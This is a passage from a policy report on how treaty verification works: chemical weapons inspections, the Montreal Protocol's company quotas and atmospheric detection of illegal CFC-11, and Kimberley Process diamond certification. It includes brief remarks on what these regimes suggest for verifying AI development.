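Two other American provisions limit inspectors more than the Convention does. The Act lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention allows a state to protect secrets through managed access, but not to refuse a routine inspection, so a president who used this power would probably put the United States in breach. American law also forbids sending samples from an inspection to a laboratory abroad. At a Schedule 3 plant the ban changes little, since the government could withhold its consent anyway. It matters more at Schedule 2 sites and in challenge inspections, where the Convention lets the team decide that samples should leave the site.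 If American laboratories do all the testing, other governments may have less confidence in a clean result.

The US Supreme Court considered the criminal provisions of the same Act in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread two toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The statute follows the Convention's very broad definition of that term, and its wording seemed to cover what she had done.

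All nine justices ruled for Bond. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six, held that the Act did not reach a purely local crime like Bond's, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over ordinary criminal cases from the states. The other three justices agreed with the result for different reasons. The majority did not decide whether the Constitution limits Congress's power to pass laws that carry out treaties, and it left the inspection provisions unchanged. The case shows drafters that when a law copies a treaty's broad terms word for word, courts may read it more narrowly than its wording suggests.

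### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only sites that a state has declared. However, any state party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another state party, declared or not. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (at least 31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. This rule strongly favours the requesting state, because a suspect government and a few allies could not block the inspection.

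The inspected state learns the site's location at least 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, they can negotiate there for up to 72 hours, but the team must get some access within 108 hours of arriving in the country. Inspectors then have 84 hours to complete their work. On the longest timetable in BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), the inspection ends 192 hours, or eight days, after the team arrives.

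A government could use the first four and a half days to clean up. To make that harder, the inspectors can watch the exits and take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary. They can check commercial vehicles as they leave, but they cannot search people or their private cars. This gap matters less at a chemical plant, where tonnes of chemicals leave traces in drains and soil, than it would at an AI developer, where someone might be able to carry the evidence out in a pocket.

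No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK guide, although Britain and others have held practice inspections with the OPCW. Some states have accused others of breaches without requesting an inspection. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of breaching the Convention at its base in Guantánamo Bay.

The risks to the accuser probably explain much of states' reluctance to request challenge inspections. A requesting state has to name the site and give the information behind its concern, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it. It may also request an inspection in return. States can ask for clarification privately at much less risk. The Office of Technology Assessment expected routine inspections to make most challenges at declared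 plants unnecessary, since a government would be unlikely to "waste" one there.

The procedure might still deter cheating even if no one uses it. But each serious case that passes without a request makes the threat less believable, and some officials and analysts have warned that it could lose all credibility.

### What inspectors find, and what they missed in Syria

Routine inspections are good at finding inaccurate declarations. They can reveal an undeclared plant on a declared site, a wrong tonnage or poor records, and they give the firm and its government a reason to correct these. No routine inspection is publicly known to have caught a private company making chemical weapons. That may be because companies don't make them, because the prospect of a visit deters them, or because anyone who did would use an undeclared site. The inspection reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily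 judge between these explanations.

In Syria, the government itself was hiding the weapons. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible.

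Industry inspections were unlikely to find Syria's chemical weapons programme, because inspectors visit declared commercial plants and check them against the government's declaration. A challenge inspection could have covered an undeclared military site, but no state requested one. The OPCW questioned Syria about its declaration for years but could not force the government to complete it.

OPCW staff obtained much wider access to sites in Syria only after Assad fell in December 2024, and they owed it to the change of government rather than to any right of inspection in the Convention. The OPCW reported in 2026 that more than 100 locations may have had some part in Syria's chemical weapons programme. Since March 2025 its staff had visited 20 of them, taken 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026 the new authorities handed over another 34 boxes of documents, containing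 more than 50,000 pages.

Inspections are therefore likely to work much better against a firm acting alone than against one that its government protects.

### The 2026 funding crisis

Inspections also depend on funding from states. By mid-October 2026 the United States, the OPCW's largest contributor, had paid only about 20% of its dues for the year, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian news item citing the *Washington Post*. The State Department had identified the OPCW as directly advancing American security and economic interests, as Stricker (2026) noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*.

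Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by late November the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because of unpaid American dues. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that she had ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) that she wanted to assess the situation and review the plans for 2027.

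Deutsch reported that the work of destroying banned munitions in Syria is at risk. Industry inspections are also operational work, so a long suspension would probably make it impossible to return to 241 inspections in 2027. National law would still require companies to file their reports and admit any inspectors who came. But each company's own government would have to do the checks, and other states would have to rely on that government's account of the results.

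## How the Montreal Protocol turned national limits into company quotas

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes ordinary chemical firms report their output but does not limit it. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits each country's output of gases that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Each government divides its country's limit among companies, and no international inspectors visit the factories.

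The Protocol took effect in January 1989. It first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and solvents, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. It now has 198 parties, including the European Union. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, says these parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

### What counts towards a national limit

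The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets separate limits on a country's production and its consumption. It defines consumption by a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Before adding these quantities up, a government multiplies each one by the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the harm a kilogram of it does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a potential of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent, has 0.8.

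Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year, exports 300 tonnes of it and imports 500 tonnes of CFC-113. Its production is 1,000 weighted tonnes. The imports count as 500 × 0.8 = 400, so the country's consumption is 1,000 + 400 − 300 = 1,100 weighted tonnes.

If the country had these same figures in 1986, the baseline year, then the 1994 limits of 25% allowed it to produce 250 weighted tonnes and consume 275. The government could choose the mix of CFCs. For example, 275 weighted tonnes could be 275 tonnes of CFC-11 or almost 344 tonnes of CFC-113. The government could not use spare CFC tonnes for halons, which are a separate group with their own limit.

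"Consumption" here means what enters a national market, not what people use or release. A tonne of CFC-11 counts in the year a factory makes it, even if it then stays in a refrigerator's insulation for 30 years. This makes the limit much easier to administer, because a government can monitor a few factories and ports instead of millions of refrigerators. But the formula leaves out leaks from old equipment. It also leaves out feedstock, which is a controlled substance entirely used up in making another chemical. The original definition of production, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, did not exclude feedstock, but the parties later added that exclusion.

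The parties can tighten the limits on a listed substance without ratifying a new agreement. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit usually takes effect after six months and binds every party, including those that voted against it. The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. After several rounds of tightening, they had to stop by 1996, apart from agreed exemptions, and developing countries had to stop by 2010. Adding a new class of substance requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

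### From the national limit to the firm

The United States divided its national limit into allowances for individual companies, first through a 1988 regulation and then under the Clean Air Act, which Congress amended for the purpose in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the allowances free to companies that had made or imported the substances in the baseline year, in proportion to their past business.

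A producer needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for every kilogram it made, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. A company that exported to another party could claim back consumption allowances. The company accounts followed the treaty's formula, so the EPA could add them up to get the national figure.

Companies could also trade their allowances. A firm with allowances for 100 tonnes but customers for only 80 could sell the other 20 tonnes of allowances to a competitor once the EPA had checked its balance. The EPA then deducted another 1% of the amount sold, here 200 kilograms, from the seller's account, so every sale slightly lowered the national total.

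Companies reported each quarter what they had made, imported and exported. Under the EPA's rules, every kilogram over a company's limit was a separate violation, and the 1990 Act set a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 a day for each violation. One excess tonne could in theory cost a company $25 million. Companies that stayed within their limits could profit from the system, because prices rose as supply shrank. Congress recovered part of that gain through a tax on CFCs, which started at $1.37 a pound in 1990.

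The European Union now charges companies for their quotas of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under Regulation 2024/573. HFCs are coolants that replaced CFCs and the first substitutes for them. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the EU measures them by the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The European Commission gives most of the quota to established producers and importers and keeps a reserve for newcomers. Since 2025, companies have paid €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of HFC-134a, a common coolant in cars, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the right to sell it costs €4,290.

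A company that exceeds its EU quota loses twice the excess from its next allocation. It may also face a national fine, and each member state must set a maximum of at least five times the market value of the gas. Companies report every year, and independent auditors check the larger companies' reports.

### Moving production between countries

A plant built to make 10,000 tonnes a year still needs staff and maintenance when falling limits allow it to make only 2,500. The Protocol therefore lets one party transfer part or all of its production limit to another. It calls this industrial rationalisation when the aim is to improve efficiency or to cover a shortage after a plant closes.

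Suppose a company had one CFC plant in each of two countries, and each plant made 10,000 tonnes in 1986. In 1994 each country could allow 2,500 tonnes. If one country transferred its whole limit to the other, the company could close its plant there and make 5,000 tonnes at the other plant. Total production would stay within the two countries' combined limit. Both governments had to notify the Secretariat of the terms by the time of the transfer.

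The 1987 text allowed transfers of production rights only for countries with fairly small CFC industries, but the parties later dropped that restriction. Countries cannot transfer their consumption limits, with a narrow exception for one class of substances. A country that closed its plant could import what it no longer made, so its refrigerator makers lost nothing. The production right belongs to the state, so a company that wanted to move production to another country needed both governments to agree to the transfer.

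### Trade with states outside the treaty

If the Montreal Protocol had limited only its parties, a state could have stayed out, kept its CFC plants running and supplied customers whose own producers were closing. Companies could also have moved production there.

Article 4 of the Protocol prevents much of this by restricting trade with states outside the treaty. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from these states from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. They also agreed on a list of products containing these substances, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that they would not import from non-parties. They considered adding goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

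The original export rule was narrower. The 1987 wording, which appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required only developing-country parties to ban exports to states outside the treaty. Developed countries could still export to those states, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption. In the example above, if all 300 tonnes of exported CFC-11 had gone to a state outside the treaty, the country's consumption would have been 1,400 weighted tonnes instead of 1,100.

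The trade measures reduced what a government gained by staying out. A country with no CFC producer would lose its supply, and a country with one would lose most of its foreign customers. Refrigerator exporters would lose sales even if they had never made CFCs themselves. Each new party also shrank the market outside the treaty. South Korea, which had a growing CFC industry and large exports of appliances and cars, joined in 1992, and the trade measures were probably an important reason.

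A state that had not joined the treaty could avoid the bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied the data to show it. The bans therefore penalised states more for failing to comply than for staying outside the treaty.

It is hard to say how much these measures contributed to the Protocol's near-universal membership, because developing countries were also offered money and substitutes were getting cheaper. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, is a useful comparison because its ban on HFC trade with non-parties begins only in 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had already ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). Some governments may have ratified early to avoid the ban, but most had several other reasons to join.

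The parties can also restrict trade to penalize a party that breaks the rules. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first replacements for CFCs. This was the first such suspension, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

### Licences and national reports

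In the mid-1990s smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, often with papers that described new gas as recycled. In 1997 the parties agreed that each must license imports and exports of new, used and recycled substances. A licence lets a customs officer check a shipment against a named company's permission. It also gives the exporting and importing governments records to compare.

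Each party must send the Secretariat its national production, import and export figures within nine months of the end of the year. By 31 October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported for 2024, all except Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Governments have a far worse record with chemical weapons declarations. But the figures reported to the Secretariat are mostly national totals, and their accuracy depends on how well each government knows its own companies.

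### Paying factories to convert

Developing countries had used few CFCs and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries finance. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without a controlled substance. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different gas, the fund can pay for the change, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Agencies such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme help carry out the projects.

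The money can therefore benefit private companies, and the fund has to avoid subsidising foreign multinationals. In its cost estimates for 2027–2029, the Protocol's technical panel deducted 15% from manufacturing funding to account for foreign ownership.

The parties dispute how much money the fund needs. The panel later estimated the need for those three years at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, 2026). Donors objected that the panel had based its estimates on the maximum consumption the treaty allows rather than actual consumption. They also pointed to the large unspent balance from the previous period. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The total is 57% of the panel's lowest figure, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

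### Company engineers on the technical panels

The Protocol requires the parties to review its limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees, which cover areas such as foams and fire suppression, report on whether substitutes work and what they cost. Many of their members have been engineers from companies that made or used the controlled substances.

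These experts also assessed each request for an exemption and advised the parties, who made the decision. Under a 1992 decision, a use was "essential" only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example.

Regulators needed the engineers because companies held most of the knowledge about substitutes. A government official could not easily tell whether a manufacturer needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, but an engineer from a rival that had stopped using it could. Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, largely credits these panels for the speed of the phase-out, because members solved problems together and kept finding that larger cuts were feasible.

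Engineers on the panels may have a conflict of interest, because their employers may sell the old substance or its replacement. The panels worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide. American growers argued that they had no good alternative, and the United States obtained exemptions for 2005, the year the phase-out was supposed to take effect, equal to more than a third of its 1991 baseline. Panels with industry members probably work best when some of the companies expect to profit from the change, as DuPont, the largest CFC maker, eventually did.

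Companies also contributed to the separate scientific assessments. NOAA (2022) credits Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, as the first to describe how important future HFC emissions would be.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every party had agreed to stop making CFC-11 for all but exempt uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Emissions should have fallen slowly as old foam and equipment leaked the CFC-11 they still held.

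Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, compared this expectation with air measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. Using models of the atmosphere, the researchers found that changes in winds could explain only part of this slowdown. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

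Readings from remote stations can show that global emissions have risen, but they are of little help in locating the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) used frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, along with weather models to work out which land the polluted air had crossed. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest, partly because much of the world has no suitable station.

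The air measurements also could not identify individual companies. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces. It reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that these companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Chinese government then stepped up its inspections of the industry.

Two papers in 2021 showed that CFC-11 emissions had fallen again. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2017 level. Emissions there of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, had fallen a year or two earlier. This is good evidence that factories had been making CFC-11 and then stopped.

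The official reports had shown nothing wrong, because companies making CFC-11 illegally did not declare it and their government either did not know or did not report it. Independent measurements exposed the production, and their publication put pressure on China to act. But the first paper appeared more than five years after emissions began to rise. The method also depends on the gas escaping and drifting across borders, and AI training that exceeded a compute quota would leave no such trace.

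There is now a similar gap for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable and to report emissions for each facility. In 2025 the technical and scientific panels found that emissions inferred from the air exceeded reported and estimated emissions by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that one delegation wanted the panels to examine eastern China in particular, but others objected, and the final decision named no region.

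In November 2026 the parties encouraged governments to share air measurements of HFC-23 voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them, and adopted no decision on the subject.

### HFC quotas and smuggling

The Kigali Amendment applies the same method to HFCs but weights them by global warming potential instead of ozone-depleting potential. It reduces HFCs without eliminating them. The baselines include part of each country's earlier HCFC use. Most developed countries follow the schedule in the first column below. Ten developing countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, follow a later schedule than other developing countries.

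| Step | Most developed countries | Most developing countries | Later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Second | 60% from 2024 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Third | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| Fourth | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

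The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. The United States again uses tradable allowances, under a law that Congress passed in 2020. In most sales, the seller now gives up extra allowances equal to 5% of the amount sold.

Everitt (2026) reported in *European HFC phase-out remains on track* that companies' legitimate sales of HFCs in the EU in 2025 were 2% below the legal maximum. That figure excludes smuggled gas, and quotas make smuggling more profitable by raising the price of legal gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Europe's Most Chilling Crime* (2021) estimated that illegal HFC trade in Europe could equal 20% to 30% of legal trade. This estimate is rough, but even 20% would far exceed the 2% margin. In 2024 American prosecutors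 brought their first case under the new law, against a man accused of smuggling refrigerants from Mexico and selling them online.

Better licensing is the obvious remedy, but governments disagree about how far to go. In 2025 several delegations objected to heavier reporting requirements and to treating weak licensing as a breach of the Protocol. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on measures against illegal trade, even voluntary ones, and postponed the subject until 2027.

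### The dispute over feedstock

When the parties excluded feedstock from the limits, they expected factories to use less of it and to lose only about 0.5% to the air. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that both expectations were wrong. Reported use of ozone-depleting feedstock rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly because companies need it to make HFCs and their replacements. The paper estimates typical losses at 3.6% of production: 2.5% in making the substance, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% in turning it into the final product.

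They then projected emissions to 2100. If losses stay at today's rates, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes return to their 1980 level in 2073. If losses fall to 0.5%, they reach it in 2066. The seven-year delay depends on guesses about demand, and the researchers give a range of six to 11 years.

An industry reply, *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026), makes two main objections. The first is that much of the growth is in substances that do relatively little harm, such as HCFC-22, and that feedstock use weighted by ozone-depleting potential was higher in 1993 than at its recent peak in 2022. The second is that the reported emission rate for feedstock use in the EU was only 0.03% in 2024.

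The first objection fairly corrects the 163% figure but has little effect on the projected delay, because Reimann and colleagues calculated each substance's effect on ozone separately. The EU figure comes from companies' reports, and the EU accounts for less than 5% of reported feedstock production and use worldwide. If the figure is accurate, it suggests that factories elsewhere could cut their losses a great deal.

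In 2025 a group of parties proposed that governments voluntarily report more data on feedstock emissions. Some delegations objected to the burden, and one pointed out that the Protocol's definition of production excludes feedstock. The talks failed even after the sponsors softened the text. EU law already requires every company that uses ozone-depleting feedstock to report how much it uses, its stocks and any emissions, including those from storage and transport.

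## How the Kimberley Process certifies diamonds

Like the Montreal Protocol, the Kimberley Process bans trade with non-participants, but it is a political arrangement among governments rather than a treaty. It aims to keep "conflict diamonds" out of the trade in rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds. Since 2003, participating governments have agreed to let rough diamonds cross their borders only with an official certificate.

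In the 1990s, rebel groups in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries sold diamonds to pay for their wars. The campaign group Global Witness published a report on the trade in December 1998 (KP Civil Society Coalition, *A Guide to the Kimberley Process*, 2015). African producers feared that consumers would stop buying diamonds altogether, so they began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000. Ministers adopted the certification scheme in November 2002.

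Governments, called participants, make the scheme's decisions. The World Diamond Council (WDC), which represents the industry, and a coalition of campaign groups attend as observers. Observers can't vote, but they join working groups and the teams that review each country's controls. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counting as one participant, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

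The scheme's core document (Kimberley Process, 2017 version) lists what each participant "should" do. Traders have legal duties only under national or EU law. In the EU, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002) forbids anyone to import rough diamonds without a valid certificate and an unbroken seal. It also requires member states to set penalties that stop offenders from profiting. The United States passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act in 2003.

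### From the mine to the importer

Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone wants to send 500 carats of rough diamonds, which weigh 100 grams, to a buyer in Antwerp.

1. The dealer buys the stones from local diggers and records the purchases. The scheme encourages governments to license every digger and trader and to make traders keep records for five years, but it does not require this.
2. The dealer takes the stones to the government's exporting authority and declares that they are not conflict diamonds. This declaration became a requirement in 2015.
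3. Officials seal the stones in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate. It lists the exporter, the importer, the weight, the value in dollars and the number of parcels.
4. In Antwerp, officials check the seal and the certificate. EU law lets them open every container or choose which ones to open according to risk. If the papers are in order, they confirm the certificate within 10 working days. If not, they detain the shipment.
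5. The Belgian authority confirms receipt to Sierra Leone, and both governments add the shipment to their statistics. Participants are supposed to publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months.

These steps make it hard to swap stones in transit or to forge the papers. The weak point comes earlier, when the dealer buys from the diggers. An official usually can't tell from a single stone which country it came from, so the certificate is only as reliable as the records used to issue it. If a smuggler sells foreign stones to a licensed dealer, the stones can leave the country with a genuine certificate.

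Information about origin also gets lost later. If the Antwerp buyer mixes these stones with others from Botswana and sends them to India, the new certificate does not have to name a country of origin, because the scheme requires one only for unmixed parcels. The scheme no longer applies once the stones are cut and polished.

### The ban on trade with non-participants

Participants must not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Exclusion is therefore the scheme's main penalty and, like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, cuts a country off from most of its lawful customers. It affects every miner in the country, including those who did nothing wrong.

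The ban conflicts with a basic rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that a government must offer the same conditions to all its trading partners. In 2003 WTO members agreed to a waiver, a formal exception to the rules. According to JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, the waiver covered every country that had taken part in the Kimberley Process and any other WTO member that wanted to join the agreement. Members have extended it several times, and a list from the WTO (2020) shows an extension from July 2018 to the end of 2024. The EU relied on the waiver when it notified the WTO of its diamond rules.

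Without the waiver, a country shut out of the market could have brought a WTO case against the participants. The participants might have defended the ban on security grounds, but the waiver made that defense unnecessary.

### What a trader promises on an invoice

Government certificates cover only stones that cross a border. Within a country, a diamond may pass through several dealers, a cutter and a jeweller, so the industry added the System of Warranties. Participating sellers print a guarantee on the invoice whenever they sell a rough or polished diamond.

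The World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties* (2024) sets out the old and new wording of the seller's warranty. Sellers used to guarantee that the stones were conflict free, "based on personal knowledge and/or written guarantees provided by the Supplier". They now guarantee this and confirm "adherence to the WDC SoW Guidelines", which also cover human rights, labour rights, corruption and money laundering. The new warranty is broader but no longer includes the seller's grounds for giving it. In practice, most sellers still have to trust their own supplier's invoice.

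The core document envisaged that independent auditors would check individual companies. Under the EU regulation, a trade body that wants official recognition must require its members to keep their invoices for at least three years and to have an independent auditor certify the records. In return, officials may accept a member's signed declaration as proof that it lawfully imported the stones it wants to export.

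The World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties Guidelines* (2018) require less. Once a year, companies must compare the warranties they received with those they issued. If a dealer with no opening stock bought 1,000 carats under warranty and sold 1,200, it would have to explain the other 200. The dealer's own accountants can do this check, and external auditors are involved only where national law provides for them. The company also fills in an online self-assessment every year and receives an identification number, which the Council describes as proof of compliance, although it proves only that the company submitted the form.

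A trader who makes a false statement risks expulsion from industry organisations. In the EU, a recognised body must expel a member that seriously breaks the rules, publicise the expulsion and notify the European Commission. A buyer may also have a legal claim. In Rubel & Ménasché's *Those warranties on diamond invoices are changing*, a former WDC general counsel says a warranty has "a certain level of enforceability". The same article reports complaints that nobody has ever strictly policed the warranties, and that many traders treat them like the licence terms people accept when they download software. The WDC's guidelines state that trade bodies "cannot be held responsible for monitoring" each company.

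### How the Republic of Congo lost its place

At first the Kimberley Process had no regular way to check what happened inside a country. In October 2003 the participants adopted voluntary peer reviews. The first two, in early 2004, covered the United Arab Emirates and Israel, according to IMPACT (2005), a Canadian campaign group. Teams from governments, industry and civil society now visit each participant at least every five years, according to the World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*. The chair can also send a special mission if there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, but only with the country's consent.

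The Republic of Congo consented to a review mission in 2004. It had been admitted the year before because it had passed the right regulations, but Global Witness points out in *Kimberley Process gets some teeth* that nobody had checked whether it enforced them. A scheme that certified countries' AI laws could make the same mistake.

Congo's diamond figures were implausible. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put its production at about 50,000 carats a year, while an Associated Press report on the Global Policy Forum site put its exports at 5.2 million, roughly 100 times as much. According to the Sun Journal, the mission concluded that almost all these stones had entered Congo without documents. Congolese officials had then sent them through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid the stricter checks in Antwerp. Congo insisted that it had mined them all itself.

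On 9 July 2004 the chair, Tim Martin of Canada, removed Congo from the list of participants. According to JCK, Congo protested that the Process had violated its own procedures. Congo had some grounds for complaint, because the core document has no procedure for expelling anyone. The chair probably had to rely on the document's rule that participants must be "willing and able" to meet the scheme's requirements.

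Some trade continued after the removal. Customs data obtained by Global Witness (2005) show that Lebanon, also outside the scheme, imported $156 million of rough diamonds from Congo. Kimberley rules do not prohibit trade between two non-participants. Still, Congo had lost its main markets, and it tightened its controls to regain admission. The participants readmitted it in 2007 after it convinced their experts, according to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*.

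### Zimbabwe's Marange fields

The Congo case was fairly simple because the numbers were so far apart and few governments had a reason to defend the country. The Zimbabwe case was harder. In late 2008 its army took control of the Marange diamond fields and drove out thousands of informal miners. Human rights groups estimated that soldiers had killed about 200 people.

The core document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that "rebel movements or their allies" use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Zimbabwe's army had killed people at Marange, but the stones were not conflict diamonds because the soldiers worked for the government. The participants could therefore object only to smuggling and poor controls. In November 2009 they made exports from Marange conditional on a plan to fix these problems, with an outside monitor.

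Kimberley Process members then disagreed about whether Zimbabwe had done enough. *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval* (AGnews, 2010) reports that a meeting in June 2010 ended in stalemate and that Zimbabwe threatened to sell millions of carats anyway. In March 2011 the chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, allowed exports with immediate effect. *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011) reports that the United States threatened to act against anyone who bought the stones, because a major partner in the mines was under American sanctions. Those sanctions probably mattered more than the chair's permission to a dealer who needed an American bank or customers.

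In November 2011 the participants agreed to let approved mines at Marange export. Global Witness, which had helped to create the scheme, left the following month.

### The Central African Republic's suspension and return

In 2013, a coalition of rebel groups called the Seleka overthrew the government of the Central African Republic. Rebels were making money from diamonds, so the case fitted the Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds, and participants suspended the country's exports within months. In 2014 they adopted a further decision on the smuggling of its diamonds (Kimberley Process, 2014).

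The suspension did more to stop lawful exports than to stop mining. A UN panel of experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats of diamonds out of the country since the suspension began. The suspension also cut off honest miners from lawful buyers abroad. Between 2015 and 2019, the participants partly eased it by allowing exports from zones that met certain conditions.

Most mining zones remained under the ban until November 2024, when the participants lifted it, citing improved conditions. *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS, says they did so "rather abruptly". IPIS reports that progress had stalled as Russia's influence grew and mercenaries from its Wagner Group arrived.

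After the Kimberley Process lifted its embargo on the Central African Republic, it no longer classed any diamonds in the world as conflict diamonds, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. But JCK also cited an International Crisis Group report from the previous month, which found that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas.

### Whether conflict diamonds really declined

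Defenders of the scheme point to how small the conflict diamond trade has become. Estimates of its share of the world diamond trade in the late 1990s ranged from about 4% to 15%. By 2013, South Africa's mining minister, Susan Shabangu, said 99% of the trade was conflict-free, according to SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). A United Nations document on the Process's work that year describes a "dramatic improvement" in security in several producing countries and attributes it largely to the scheme.

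The timing weakens this claim. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme began. UN sanctions on rebel diamonds had started earlier, and military defeat did much to end both wars. The scheme may have helped prevent similar wars since, but that is very hard to show.

The 99% figure also depends on the definition of conflict diamonds, which excludes those linked to violence by government forces, as at Marange. When the participants lifted the ban on diamonds from the Central African Republic, that decision reduced the official share of conflict diamonds to zero, regardless of what was happening in the mining areas.

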